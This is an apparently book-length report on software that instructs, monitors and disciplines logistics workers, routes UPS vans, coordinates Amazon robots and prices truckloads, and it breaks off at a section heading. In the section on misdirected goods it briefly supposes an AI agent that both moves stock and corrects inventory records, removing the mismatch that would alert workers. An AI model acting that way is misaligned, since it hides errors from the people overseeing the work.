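Many of the vans also carry cameras that detect missed stop signs, unfastened seat belts and drivers looking at their phones. The camera warns the driver aloud and uploads a clip. These events count toward the driver's score and the score of the contractor that employs the driver. The contractor's bonus depends partly on its score. Drivers told Vice in 2021 that they were marked down for following too closely when another car cut in front of them.

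Amazon responds that the cameras are there for safety, and it reported 48% fewer accidents in a pilot. Some reduction is plausible, since a spoken warning reaches the driver immediately. But the cameras can warn drivers without scoring them, so the safety case is stronger for the cameras than for using their data to rank people.

### What a supervisor has to confirm

The best-known document on automated discipline is a letter from an Amazon lawyer, which The Verge published in 2019. It described a system at a Baltimore warehouse that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without supervisors' input. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Supervisors could override the system, and Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically. Both descriptions can be accurate if the software acts unless a person steps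 in, but that arrangement still delegates the decision to the software.

Such systems seem to be less common than software that gives instructions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool. The results, published in 2025, cover firms in general, not just those in logistics.

| Share of managers whose firms have such tools | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
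|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Across all six countries, 14% reported tools for sanctioning poor performance and 23% tools for rewarding good performance. Among managers who used any of the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

The survey's definition is so broad that it includes programs that collect data about workers but never process it. Other surveys put adoption between 14.5% and 51.3% of firms, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which finds that most tools assist managers and do not fully automate decisions. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, by European Commission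 researchers, calls full automation of management impossible in regular workplaces. That may be true of a manager's whole job, but a warehouse can keep its managers and still leave every picking instruction to software.

Amazon's staffing pilot shows how the boundary between software recommendations and managers' decisions can move. Managers ignored the recommendations, as BGR reports, and found loopholes that let them add staff hours. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a fuller account of the same Business Insider reporting. It says some warehouses edited time records to hide labor hours, and a planning document set enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Amazon replied that the documents were early and unrepresentative, that the pilot covers a few US sites, and that managers make the final staffing decisions, with the tools helping them decide more consistently.

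The documents also argue that Amazon can't measure how accurate the algorithm is unless managers follow its plan. This is partly right, but if every manager has to comply, Amazon can no longer compare the algorithm with human judgment. Enforcing the plan only on randomly chosen shifts would preserve that comparison.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

Some workers depart from the software's instructions. At Alibaba, software specifies which box packers should use and in what order they should pack the items. In an experiment there, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

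They attribute packers' departures from the algorithm's instructions to two causes. Sometimes the packer had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. Other times, the prescribed arrangement was too hard to reproduce, or the packer didn't want to try. An algorithm that maximizes the use of space may produce a plan that works only if every item goes in at exactly the right angle.

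The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm in a two-week experiment in 2018 that covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages (Van Mieghem, 2022). For the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

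This is strong evidence that workers' departures from instructions contain useful information, as the store managers' changes to order dates did in the previous section. The new algorithm gave packers instructions they were more willing or able to follow. More than a fifth of the targeted packages still went into a larger box, so many departures remained unexplained or unavoidable.

A second Alibaba experiment tested workers' attitudes to being managed by software. For 15 days, half the pickers in a warehouse received their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm to distribute the work, and the others received theirs from a person. Productivity was 17.9% higher on average in the algorithm group, UCLA Anderson Review reports, and the pickers apparently considered the machine fairer. This supports the employers' argument about consistency. However, the experiment was too short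 to show whether the effect lasts, and the machine only handed out work and didn't discipline anyone.

### Pace and injury

A December 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, describes two internal Amazon studies. Project Soteria found a link between working speed and injuries. Project Elderwand estimated that the risk of back injury rose for workers who picked more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds. The committee said Amazon rejected changes that might have slowed the work. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis flawed, and that its injury rates had fallen.

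The studies are useful because Amazon had detailed data on both pace and injuries, but outsiders can't check them. An association also doesn't show that slower targets would prevent a given number of injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, provides better evidence on a related question. It compares injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were 40% lower in the robotic warehouses, but less severe injuries were 77% higher. A likely explanation is that robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting and leave people repeating the same movements faster. Both Amazon's claim that automation improves safety and workers' complaints about strain could therefore be right.

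### How the robots are coordinated

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, a robot slides under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a station where a worker takes out the item shown on a screen. Elsewhere, robots carry single packages to the chute for their destination. A central program gives each robot its task and also has to keep the robots from blocking one another.

DeepFleet is a group of neural networks that Amazon trained to predict this traffic. The company's paper *DeepFleet* (2025) represents the floor as a network of points joined by permitted moves. For each robot, the data include its position, the direction it faces, its goal and whether it is carrying anything. The model predicts whether the robot will next move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A simulator works out the new positions, and the model predicts again from there.

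The best of the four designs uses data on each robot and its 30 nearest neighbors. Amazon tested it on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had left out of the training data, predicting 60 seconds ahead. The predicted paths were on average 8.7 meters from the real ones after the researchers aligned them in time. The model was much better at predicting congestion. If robots take 100 seconds over trips that would take 80 on an empty floor, they lose 20% of their time to traffic. The model's estimate of that share was off by 3.4%, so it would predict roughly 19.3% or 20.7%. A design that represented the floor as an image, with each robot as a pixel, was off by 187%.

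Amazon's descriptions leave some doubt about how much DeepFleet controls. When Amazon announced the system, it said DeepFleet would cut the robot fleet's travel time by 10%. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, wrote that it could already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion. But the DeepFleet paper, from the same month, describes prediction and presents uses beyond simulation as an eventual hope. Regardless of how much DeepFleet controls, software assigns tasks and steers robots without human approval, because nobody could review every turn by every robot.

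### What the automation figures count

UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that 68.5% of the company's US volume passed through buildings with automation at the end of the second quarter of 2026, up from 64% a year earlier. She also said a package costs about 28% less to handle in an automated building, Supply Chain Dive reports. The 68.5% figure doesn't measure whether people or software make decisions about the packages, since a building may qualify because machines unload its trailers. UPS is also closing nearly 150 buildings over two years, which can raise the automated share without any new machines, although Tomé said the increase represented 337 million more packages.

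MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics and Mecalux, which sells warehouse equipment and software, asked about decisions more directly in a survey of nearly 2,000 people working in 21 countries. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions by 2028* (2026) reports that 57% expected AI to autonomously "make or execute" over a quarter of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses by 2028. Under that wording, a robot that carries out a person's decision would count. Warehouses that let software choose every walking path may have passed a quarter years ago, if each path counts as a decision.

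In the survey's figures on current practice, AI agents moved inventory without human approval in 51% of the uses that respondents described, and corrected data in 42%. They could make commitments to customers in 22% and financial decisions in 12%. These are shares of uses, not of decisions, so they don't show how many items the agents moved. Still, companies seem most willing to remove approval from the two tasks that determine where goods are and what location is recorded for them.

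Robots still need people when something goes wrong. Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company, told Fortune (2026) that a new model had roughly halved how often its robots needed human help in live operations. The company had aimed the model at the situations where robots most often got stuck.

### Rules that put a person back in

American warehouse quota laws mostly give workers information and limit the targets. California's, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the possible penalty for missing it. A quota can't prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom, and workers can request their own speed data for the previous 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. None of these laws requires a person to set the target or assign each task.

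The effect of quota laws depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed. It said it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their peers. Workers may find it harder to plan around a target that changes with their coworkers' speed than around a fixed one.

In December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, finding that the three scanner indicators were excessive and that Amazon kept too much detailed data for too long. It accepted that a warehouse may need real-time data to help a worker or reassign tasks, but objected to measuring interruptions so closely that workers might have to justify every short pause. Amazon said such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency, and it appealed to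 France's highest administrative court.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have a person decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also explain such decisions and review them on request. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. It protects many couriers who get work through an app, but not ordinary warehouse employees who get their instructions from a scanner. Those employees have a more general right under EU data protection law to challenge fully automated decisions with serious effects, which would cover a dismissal more easily than a picking task.

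The EU's AI Act would reach more workplaces. It classifies AI as high-risk when employers use it to monitor performance, decide on dismissals or assign tasks based on individual behavior, and it requires human oversight of these systems. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. Even then, some systems may not be covered, because algorithmic management can consist of fixed rules written by people, as the EU agency Eurofound notes. For example, a rule that flags every scanner idle for ten minutes need not involve AI.

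Contracts and consultation can fill some of the gap, and dockworkers have negotiated their own limits. In the OECD's survey, almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response to the survey, objects that the people consulted were mostly managers.

### Would workers notice misdirected goods?

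Workers are well placed to notice errors they can see or feel. A packer knows when a kettle won't fit in its box, and a driver knows when a building has no flat 12. Scanners add another check by rejecting an item that doesn't match the task.

A wrong destination can pass these checks, as it did when Bristol's kettles went to Leeds, because the instruction and the label usually come from the same record. The picker's screen shows the right shelf, the kettles scan correctly, and the pallet label matches the loading instructions. Nobody handling the pallet has any evidence of a mistake unless they know what Bristol needs. At a station served by robots, the worker may not know which part of the building the shelf came from. An agent that both moves stock and corrects the records could remove the mismatch that would otherwise have alerted someone.

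A worker who suspects a problem with a shipment still has reasons to keep going. Finding a supervisor and explaining the problem might take five minutes, which the indicators in Amazon's French warehouses would have recorded as a gap. The worker is certain to lose that time, and the suspicion will usually be wrong because most odd-looking shipments are legitimate. A firm could make reporting easier by letting workers pause the clock while they do it.

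People notice some patterns that no single scan would show. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports complaints that Amazon's staffing software caused packages to keep circulating through a warehouse instead of being processed the first time. This was noticeable because the packages came back to the same building and got in the way, which doesn't happen when packages leave on time for the wrong city.

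Future buildings may have fewer people to notice either kind. Amazon plans to open a pilot delivery station in 2028 where robots and AI would process packages before they go onto vehicles, then five more in 2029 and ten in 2030, according to documents described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026).

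## How much do routing systems decide at parcel carriers?

At the large parcel carriers, software usually works out the order of the stops before a driver leaves the depot. Drivers can still deviate from that order, and many do. UPS's system, On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION), is the best documented. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes its development from inside the company, including a first version that failed.

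### Routes that drivers couldn't use

Since the 1970s, UPS engineers had planned deliveries around a "base route", a fixed path along every street in an area. Each van covered part of the path. Workers loaded its shelves in roughly that order, and the driver followed the path with some adjustments, such as detours for packages due by a certain time. From 2003, software printed a label showing each package's van and shelf, and handheld computers showed drivers a list of stops that still followed the base route.

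ORION's developers wanted to replace that list with a cheaper order. They treated each van's 140 to 160 stops as a traveling salesman problem, the routing problem for a single van, and added time windows for some deliveries. Lab tests showed savings. But a team then took stops from real routes, drove the recommended order in a car, and after several months the team concluded that UPS's drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the developers 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

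The objective had left out much of what made a route workable. The order of stops changed from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have spent longer searching the shelves. The program also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when a driver had to visit them for pickups, presumably because that saved a second visit. But businesses expected their packages in the morning. Some maps also put customers in the wrong place.

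### Bringing back the base route

For the second attempt, the team spent months manually building versions of one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules about what made a route good. The team eventually decided to include the base route in the calculation.

Delivery records might show, for example, that a customer has been anywhere from third to tenth on the route, depending on the day. ORION adds a penalty for each place outside that range, and looks for the order with the lowest total of

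travel and service cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + position penalties.

UPS keeps the details secret, but suppose the position penalty is $1 per place. Moving this customer to 14th adds $4, so the program does it only if the new order saves more than $4 in driving. ORION also penalizes left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, which can cause accidents. Planners can change the ranges, for instance at Christmas, when a heavily loaded van may have to stay close to the base route.

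Drivers had always adjusted the base route themselves, but Holland and colleagues report that ORION's adjustments were better on average. In one example, a driver had gone to two neighborhoods twice each, and ORION's route went to each once and was 30 miles shorter. During a demonstration ride in 2007, the vice president of industrial engineering asked whether UPS had been "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

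### What the savings figures measure

In 2008, UPS tested ORION at a center with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania. The test covered every route because improving some routes can make others worse. The center's overall results did not improve until the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the staff. UPS then tested ORION at ten more centers, and it expected all 55,000 of its US drivers to be using the system by the end of 2016.

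UPS put the cost of ORION at more than $295 million and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year and cut annual driving by 100 million miles. A UPS finance group outside the project checked the estimates. The reduction is about 7 miles per driver per working day, which fits the 6 to 8 miles in FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25*. UPS also told FreightWaves that cutting one mile a day from each driver's route saves $50 million a year. At that rate, cutting 6 to 8 miles saves exactly $300 million to $400 million, so UPS probably calculated the dollar figure by multiplying the mileage by a standard rate.

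Some of the saving may not come from the algorithm. Before a center could start, it had to update its time-and-motion data and check its base routes, and staff spent about six days preparing each route. Holland and colleagues describe no comparison with centers that got the better maps and data without the algorithm. The deployment team also stayed at each center until it had shown a required level of improvement for at least two weeks. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a center could pass during an unusually good two weeks.

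### Following the trace

Jack Levis, who led the ORION project at UPS, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that deploying the system took about twice as much effort as building it. ORION may send a driver past three deliveries because serving them later shortens the whole day, and Levis says drivers hate that. Every driver took two simulated rides with ORION before having to follow its routes. UPS also changed how it evaluated drivers, measuring whether they followed or overrode ORION's routes and whether they kept their maps up to date, but not how much money they saved.

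UPS's paper gives no compliance rate. The available number is a company target of 85% "trace", meaning adherence to ORION's order. It comes from *Meet ORION* (2014), by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the drivers' union. Drivers could break trace, but managers called in those who fell below 85% or drove more miles than ORION had projected. TDU opposes this kind of monitoring and was writing early in the rollout, when about 7,000 drivers used the system. Still, its account is consistent with what Levis said about evaluation.

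If trace counts stops, a driver with 140 stops could use local knowledge to take 21 out of order and still meet the target. But Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers can do better than ORION, and a driver who has used up the allowance has a reason to follow ORION's route even when she knows a better one. Amazon's buyers had a similar incentive when they had to justify each override.

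### Amazon asks for the drivers' routes

In 2021, Amazon ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge with MIT to find a way to learn from drivers' changes to its computed routes. It asked entrants to predict the routes that good drivers had taken instead of finding the shortest ones. Amazon said drivers often depart from its routes because they know where to park, which roads are difficult and which stops go together.

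Cook, Held and Helsgaun describe the data and their winning entry in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 US depots, averaging 148 stops each. For each route, it gave estimated travel times between stops, the order the driver had followed and a quality rating. Judges then tested the programs on 3,072 hidden routes. The score, which was 0 for a perfect match, combined two measures of how far a predicted order was from the driver's, one of which took travel time into account.

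Cook and colleagues also compared several kinds of route on 1,107 of the released routes that Amazon had rated highly.

| Route | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Not given | 0.915 |
| Shortest route | 3 h 1 min | 0.070 |
| Shortest route that finishes each zone before starting another | 3 h 7 min | 0.049 |
| Improved version of the winning method | Not given | 0.020 |
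| Driver's route | 3 h 24 min | 0 |

Amazon divides each delivery area into small zones, with about seven stops per zone on a typical route, and drivers mostly finished one zone before starting the next. The winning program copied this habit. It chose the order of the zones by finding the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, giving extra weight to highly rated routes. It also used patterns in the zone codes, such as one driver's route through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. The program added a penalty for each broken rule and accepted a change to the route only if it shortened the trip without raising the total penalty.

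The entry won $100,000 with a score of 0.0248, compared with 0.0353 for the runner-up. It contained no neural network and used 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed for learning from the data.

The drivers' routes were 12.9% longer than the shortest ones, so the shortest-route objective clearly omits something, but it is less clear how much of that is the drivers' knowledge. The zones are Amazon's, and drivers may have grouped their stops by zone because Amazon's software did. Cook and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is hard to resolve because Amazon did not release the routes it had proposed. A later analysis of the same data, *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026), also finds that drivers group stops by zone, but it lacks the proposed routes too. Either way, finishing each zone accounts for only about 6 of the 23 extra minutes.

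The contest also rewarded entries for imitating the drivers' routes, so it did not test whether those routes were better. The travel times exclude time spent at each stop, and a driver who takes a longer route but parks more easily could finish earlier.

Deutsche Post uses a similar method in its daily operations. *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning* (Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues, 2023) describes software that learns from past deliveries which stops should come before others, and plans custom routes for couriers in about 13,000 districts. *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post* (Arikan and Witt) gives examples of what couriers know, such as which neighbor will take a parcel and at what time. The main benefit that Arıkan and colleagues report is more accurate delivery times for 1.6 million parcels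 a day. To provide these, the software only has to predict what the courier will do, even if another choice would be faster.

### Do drivers' changes save time?

The most detailed recent measurements suggest that couriers usually don't follow the quickest route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, analyzed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops by couriers for the logistics company Cainiao in Shanghai. After each delivery, they calculated the quickest way to finish the route and checked whether the courier's next stop matched. It matched 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two packages left, when a random choice would match 50% of the time, and below 30% with 14 or more left. Couriers strongly preferred nearby stops, even when going farther first would have shortened the whole route.

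The researchers estimate that the median route took 54% longer than the quickest one, and that only 6.2% of routes matched or beat it. The median route also took 51% longer than the model predicted, which suggests that the couriers weren't simply avoiding traffic the model didn't account for. If they had been, their routes should have been faster than predicted.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Nobody drove the quickest routes, so their times are only predictions. On new data, the model explained about 60% of the variation in its measure of speed. A program that searches for the lowest total time will tend to pick legs whose times the model has underestimated, so the quickest routes would probably have run late too. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had. Some couriers may never have seen a recommended route, so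 the 47% is not a compliance rate.

*When to Match* (2026) cites research that found a smaller gap among real drivers, whose trips took an average of 21%, or 3.8 minutes, longer than the shortest route. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen, 2025) used more than 20,000 routes from a Norwegian company to predict deviations 19% more accurately than earlier methods. A carrier could use such predictions to plan routes that drivers will follow, but the predictions don't show whether a deviation saved time.

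None of these studies is a randomized experiment. A trial that required couriers to follow the computed order on randomly chosen days would have to compare whole shifts and count failed deliveries, because a courier may take a detour to reach a shop while it is open.

### Recalculating during the day

In the original version of ORION, the order of stops was fixed once the van left. During the roughly four hours it took workers to load the vans, ORION recalculated every route from scratch each minute. The local dispatcher could move packages between vans or change settings, such as how far ahead of its deadline a package should arrive. Drivers could look at the route on a map before leaving.

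Around 2020, UPS announced Dynamic Optimization, which recalculates a route throughout the day as traffic, pickups and delivery orders change. By then, ORION covered more than 66,000 routes in the United States, Canada and Europe. UPS's turn-by-turn navigation had followed the order of stops set in the morning, and the new feature would also update those directions.

The announcement mentions no dispatcher who approves each new order of stops. The driver is therefore probably the only person who reviews it, and has less time to do so than in the morning. Recalculation could also bring back a problem from ORION's first version. Workers have already loaded the van for the morning order, so each change may save driving but add time spent looking for packages.

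### Moving packages between sorting sites

UPS uses a separate Network Planning Tool for the flow of packages between buildings. As FreightWaves describes it, engineers make the decisions. If a problem threatens to block one sorting site, they can use the tool to send packages to another with spare capacity. They can also switch packages to planes or trains before a delay occurs.

These decisions affect far more packages than a change to one van's route. In 2023, as customers switched to other carriers during UPS's contract talks with the Teamsters, the company used its planning tools to move packages from conventional hubs to automated ones. Chief executive Carol Tomé said the tools did in an afternoon what used to take a team of engineers months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Labor hours fell by nearly 10% and the number of packages by 9.9%, so hours per package hardly changed. Cutting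 hours as fast as volume fell was still an achievement for a network with so many fixed sites. The Next Web's *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network* later gave 9.9% as the reduction in labor hours, which makes the result look more like a productivity gain.

UPS's "digital twin" is a software model of its buildings, air and ground networks and package flows that updates every 10 minutes. In June 2026, UPS said it was expanding the model to all its modes of transportation. UPS's *Proof Over Promises* says the twin tracks performance so that the network can "adjust and self-heal in real time", and that the planning tools produce "execution-ready plans" before disruptions affect service. Neither phrase makes clear whether a person has to approve the change. In a 2026 interview with Supply Chain Dive, Mallory Freeman, who runs data analytics at UPS, described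 a more modest role, in which data informs possible adjustments during peak season or bad weather. The release also uses the future tense, saying the network "will dynamically adapt". Self-healing is probably still more of a goal than current practice at UPS.

### Driver, dispatcher and system

UPS's accounts suggest this division of authority:

| Decision | Who or what decides | Who can change it |
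|---|---|---|
| Which van carries a package | Dispatcher, with planning software | Dispatcher |
| Order of stops in the morning | ORION | Dispatcher, through settings; driver, on the road |
| New order during the day | ORION | Driver |
| Which sorting site handles a flow of packages | Engineers, with the Network Planning Tool | Engineers |
| Adjustments based on the digital twin | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

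The first row may be out of date. Levis told Chiappinelli that he saw no reason ORION couldn't assign packages to vans, and that UPS was working on it. He also expected a similar system to choose the trailer and sorting site for packages traveling between cities. Those changes would automate more of the dispatchers' and engineers' work than of the drivers'.

The order of stops is a decision delegated to the routing system, since the system's order takes effect unless the driver changes it. Drivers have more freedom here than warehouse pickers do, although UPS's targets discourage them from using much of it. Drivers can change the order of stops, but they must still deliver each package to the address on its label.

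## Who prices and assigns truckloads in digital freight brokerage?

A freight broker usually has no trucks. It sells delivery to a shipper (a firm with goods to move), pays a trucking company (the carrier) to haul the goods, and keeps the difference. At the most automated brokers, software sets both the shipper's price and the carrier's pay, then offers the load to carriers. A carrier still has to accept the load, whereas a parcel company's software routes vans that the company controls.

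### Contract and spot loads

Shippers buy truckload service in two ways. Under a contract, the shipper and a carrier or broker agree on a price for a regular route, often for a year. On the spot market, they agree on a price for a single load, usually days or hours before pickup.

Carriers frequently reject contracted loads because they have found others that pay better, according to The Columbian. A rejected load goes to backup carriers and then to the spot market, where any carrier can bid. A broker that has promised a shipper a fixed price may therefore have to hire a truck at that day's spot price.

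### One load, from email to payment

In slides from May, C.H. Robinson (2026), a broker that says it moves more truckload freight than any other company in North America, describes an AI agent that uses a pricing program to answer customers' emailed requests for truckload quotes. The company says this takes 32 seconds. The slides show no person checking the quote before it goes out. The account team sets the pricing strategy beforehand and gives feedback afterward.

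To set a price, a broker has to predict what a carrier will charge. For example, a broker that expects to pay $1,750 might quote $2,000. If the retailer agrees, C.H. Robinson's agents can create the order in 90 seconds and set an appointment in one minute, according to the company. The load then appears on a load board, an online list where carriers look for work.

The broker now has to find a truck for about $1,750. *Coordinating Spot and Contract Supply in Freight Marketplaces* (2026) models this as a Markov decision process, a series of choices that each depend only on the current situation. The platform posts a price and can change it until a carrier accepts or time runs out. If no carrier accepts, the platform pays a penalty.

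Suppose there is time for two offers. The program estimates that $1,670 has a 50% chance of attracting a carrier and $1,800 has a 90% chance. If both offers fail, the broker's staff will find a truck by phone for $2,100. The program works backward from the second offer:

- Offering $1,800 costs 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 2,100 = $1,830 on average.
- Offering $1,670 costs 0.5 × 1,670 + 0.5 × 2,100 = $1,885 on average.

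The second offer should therefore be $1,800. Starting low is then safer, because a failed first offer leads to an average cost of $1,830 instead of $2,100. Starting at $1,670 costs 0.5 × 1,670 + 0.5 × 1,830 = $1,750 on average across the possible outcomes, which is the figure behind the quote. Starting at $1,800 costs $1,803.

After a carrier accepts, the broker tracks the load, bills the retailer and pays the carrier. C.H. Robinson also has software agents for tracking, documents and settlement. In one example from its slides, for shipments that share a truck, an agent calls the carrier to ask whether it has picked up the goods. If the carrier says they weren't ready, the software works out the next step or passes the problem to a person.

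### When $1,750 becomes $2,100

If both offers fail, the broker pays $2,100 and loses $100 on a load that should have earned it $250. One such loss doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast included a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) of paying $2,100 for a load. The profit on the other loads more than covers these losses.

The broker has a bigger problem if the program's probabilities are out of date. Suppose trucks have become scarcer, and carriers accept the two offers only 25% and 50% of the time. Carriers then reject both offers for 37.5% of loads (0.75 × 0.5), and the broker pays $2,100 for each of those loads. The average cost rises to $1,880, and the average profit, before paying staff, falls from $250 to $120.

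Competition makes this worse, because a broker tends to win the loads it has priced too low. If the retailer asked five brokers for a quote, the lowest probably came from one whose program had underestimated the cost.

Such errors matter because margins are thin. In the example, a rise of just over 14% in the cost of trucks eliminates the profit on a fixed $2,000 price. In the first quarter of 2026, truckload spot costs in North America were about 19% higher than a year earlier, and the gross margin of C.H. Robinson's North American trucking unit was 14.6%, according to MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

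C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that it kept its gross profit per truckload flat over the year to the second quarter, and it credits this partly to better pricing. It doesn't separate the effect of its software from the effect of its managers' decisions about which business to take.

### Convoy's rise and closure

Convoy, a Seattle company that launched in 2015, was the best-known attempt to build a broker around this kind of software. The Columbian reports that its founders, Dan Lewis and Grant Goodale, wanted to use an app to organize small trucking companies into a large virtual fleet and win business from large corporations. Convoy began with freight that bigger carriers didn't want. Its customers later included Home Depot, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

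In April 2022, Convoy expected to pass $1 billion in annual revenue and investors valued it at $3.8 billion, but it closed 18 months later. Soper and Chapman (2023), in *Convoy, a Bezos-backed trucking tech company valued at $3.8 billion last year*, report that it had raised more than $1 billion and had already cut its staff from 1,500 to about 500. It was weeks from running out of money when a four-month search for a buyer failed.

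### What happened to the loads

Convoy's load board went blank on October 18, 2023. The company told customers that it had canceled all shipments in its marketplace and that they could deal directly with the carriers already booked, according to FreightWaves' *Convoy cancels all shipments, load board is empty, announcement upcoming*. Overdrive's *Convoy cancelling all loads?* reports that a representative denied Convoy was going out of business and blamed a technical error.

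In a memo to employees the next day, which GeekWire published in full, Lewis wrote that staff had spent the past few days making sure that loads already on the road reached their destinations, and that the work was nearly finished. So the company needed people to wind down operations safely, even though software had made most of the bookings.

The carriers had a harder time. One driver commented under the FreightWaves report that he was on his last Convoy load when the news broke, couldn't get answers from the company, and still had its rental trailer. Three carriers gave FreightWaves documents showing that Convoy hadn't paid them for completed loads. FreightCaviar reports that one claimed almost $160,000 for 203 loads.

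Convoy seems to have been fairly easy for shippers to replace, because the trucks and drivers belonged to other companies and shippers could keep using the same carrier without the broker. Brokers normally try to prevent this. Overdrive's *Convoy's collapse* explains that brokers use contracts to stop carriers from soliciting their customers, because a carrier that deals directly with a shipper no longer needs a broker.

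But Convoy's closure was an easy test. Trucks were plentiful at the time, so a shipper whose carrier dropped out had a good chance of finding another. Convoy was also small. *Coordinating Spot and Contract Supply in Freight Marketplaces* estimates that the American truckload industry takes in close to $1 trillion a year, and even the $1 billion in revenue Convoy had hoped for would have been about 0.1% of that. If a much larger broker failed when trucks were scarce, many shippers would be looking for replacements at the same time.

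### Why Convoy failed

Lewis blamed a "massive freight recession" and a lack of investment, which hurt both Convoy and its most likely buyer. Falling freight rates hurt a broker even if it keeps the same percentage margin. If the price of the kettle load drops from $2,000 to $1,500, a 12.5% margin brings in about $188 instead of $250 for the same work.

Other digital brokers also suffered. Overdrive reports that revenue through J.B. Hunt's digital marketplace fell to $169 million in the third quarter of 2023 from $391 million a year earlier. Convoy relied on small carriers. Avery Vise, a trucking analyst, told GeekWire that shippers could get good rates from large carriers because trucks were plentiful.

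Convoy closed during the recession, while J.B. Hunt and C.H. Robinson survived it. One difference is that Convoy depended on outside money. Lewis acknowledged in his memo that the company's finances weren't strong enough to withstand the downturn without more funding. Petersen, chief executive of Flexport, the logistics company that bought Convoy's software, wrote to his staff that Convoy had never grown large enough to make a profit. He pointed to the costs of pursuing the largest customers in a competitive market that rivals could easily enter.

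Petersen had a reason to blame the business and praise the technology he had just bought. But a former Convoy executive told GeekWire that the technology hadn't given the company enough of an advantage, because competitors had similar apps or quickly copied new features. Both accounts can be true, since Convoy's software could have booked trucks very efficiently without earning the company much. Rivals with similar tools would cut prices, passing most of the savings to shippers. Convoy probably needed so much outside money because its margins were thin and its technology was copied, and that money ran out in 2023 because of the recession.

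### The software's later owners

Flexport bought Convoy's software in November 2023, reportedly for $16 million, and relaunched the service without taking on Convoy's business or liabilities, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In July 2025 Flexport agreed to sell the software to DAT, which runs load boards, for a reported price of nearly $250 million, according to FreightWaves' *Less than 2 years after Flexport bought Convoy’s tech stack*. Neither price is confirmed. If they are roughly right, Flexport got the software at a bankruptcy bargain, and DAT's price was still only about a fifteenth of Convoy's peak valuation.

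The software's owners have also published the highest automation figure in freight brokerage. Petersen wrote in 2023 that the software "fully automates the supply side for 98% of loads booked". The supply side is the broker's dealings with carriers, so the figure excludes any work staff did with shippers. In 2025, he made a much broader claim, telling FreightWaves that Flexport's brokerage handled about 100,000 loads a year and completed 98% of them with no human involvement.

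The automation rate also depends on which loads are counted. DAT's chief executive, Jeff Clementz, described how a broker might put a load on the Convoy platform first and work it through a load board only if nobody took it. If a broker tries 1,000 loads this way and the platform books 700, 686 of them without staff involvement, the automation rate is 98% of booked loads but about 69% of all the loads tried. Clementz expected ordinary load boards to remain the main way of using DAT "for quite a long time".

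### AI agents at C.H. Robinson and its rivals

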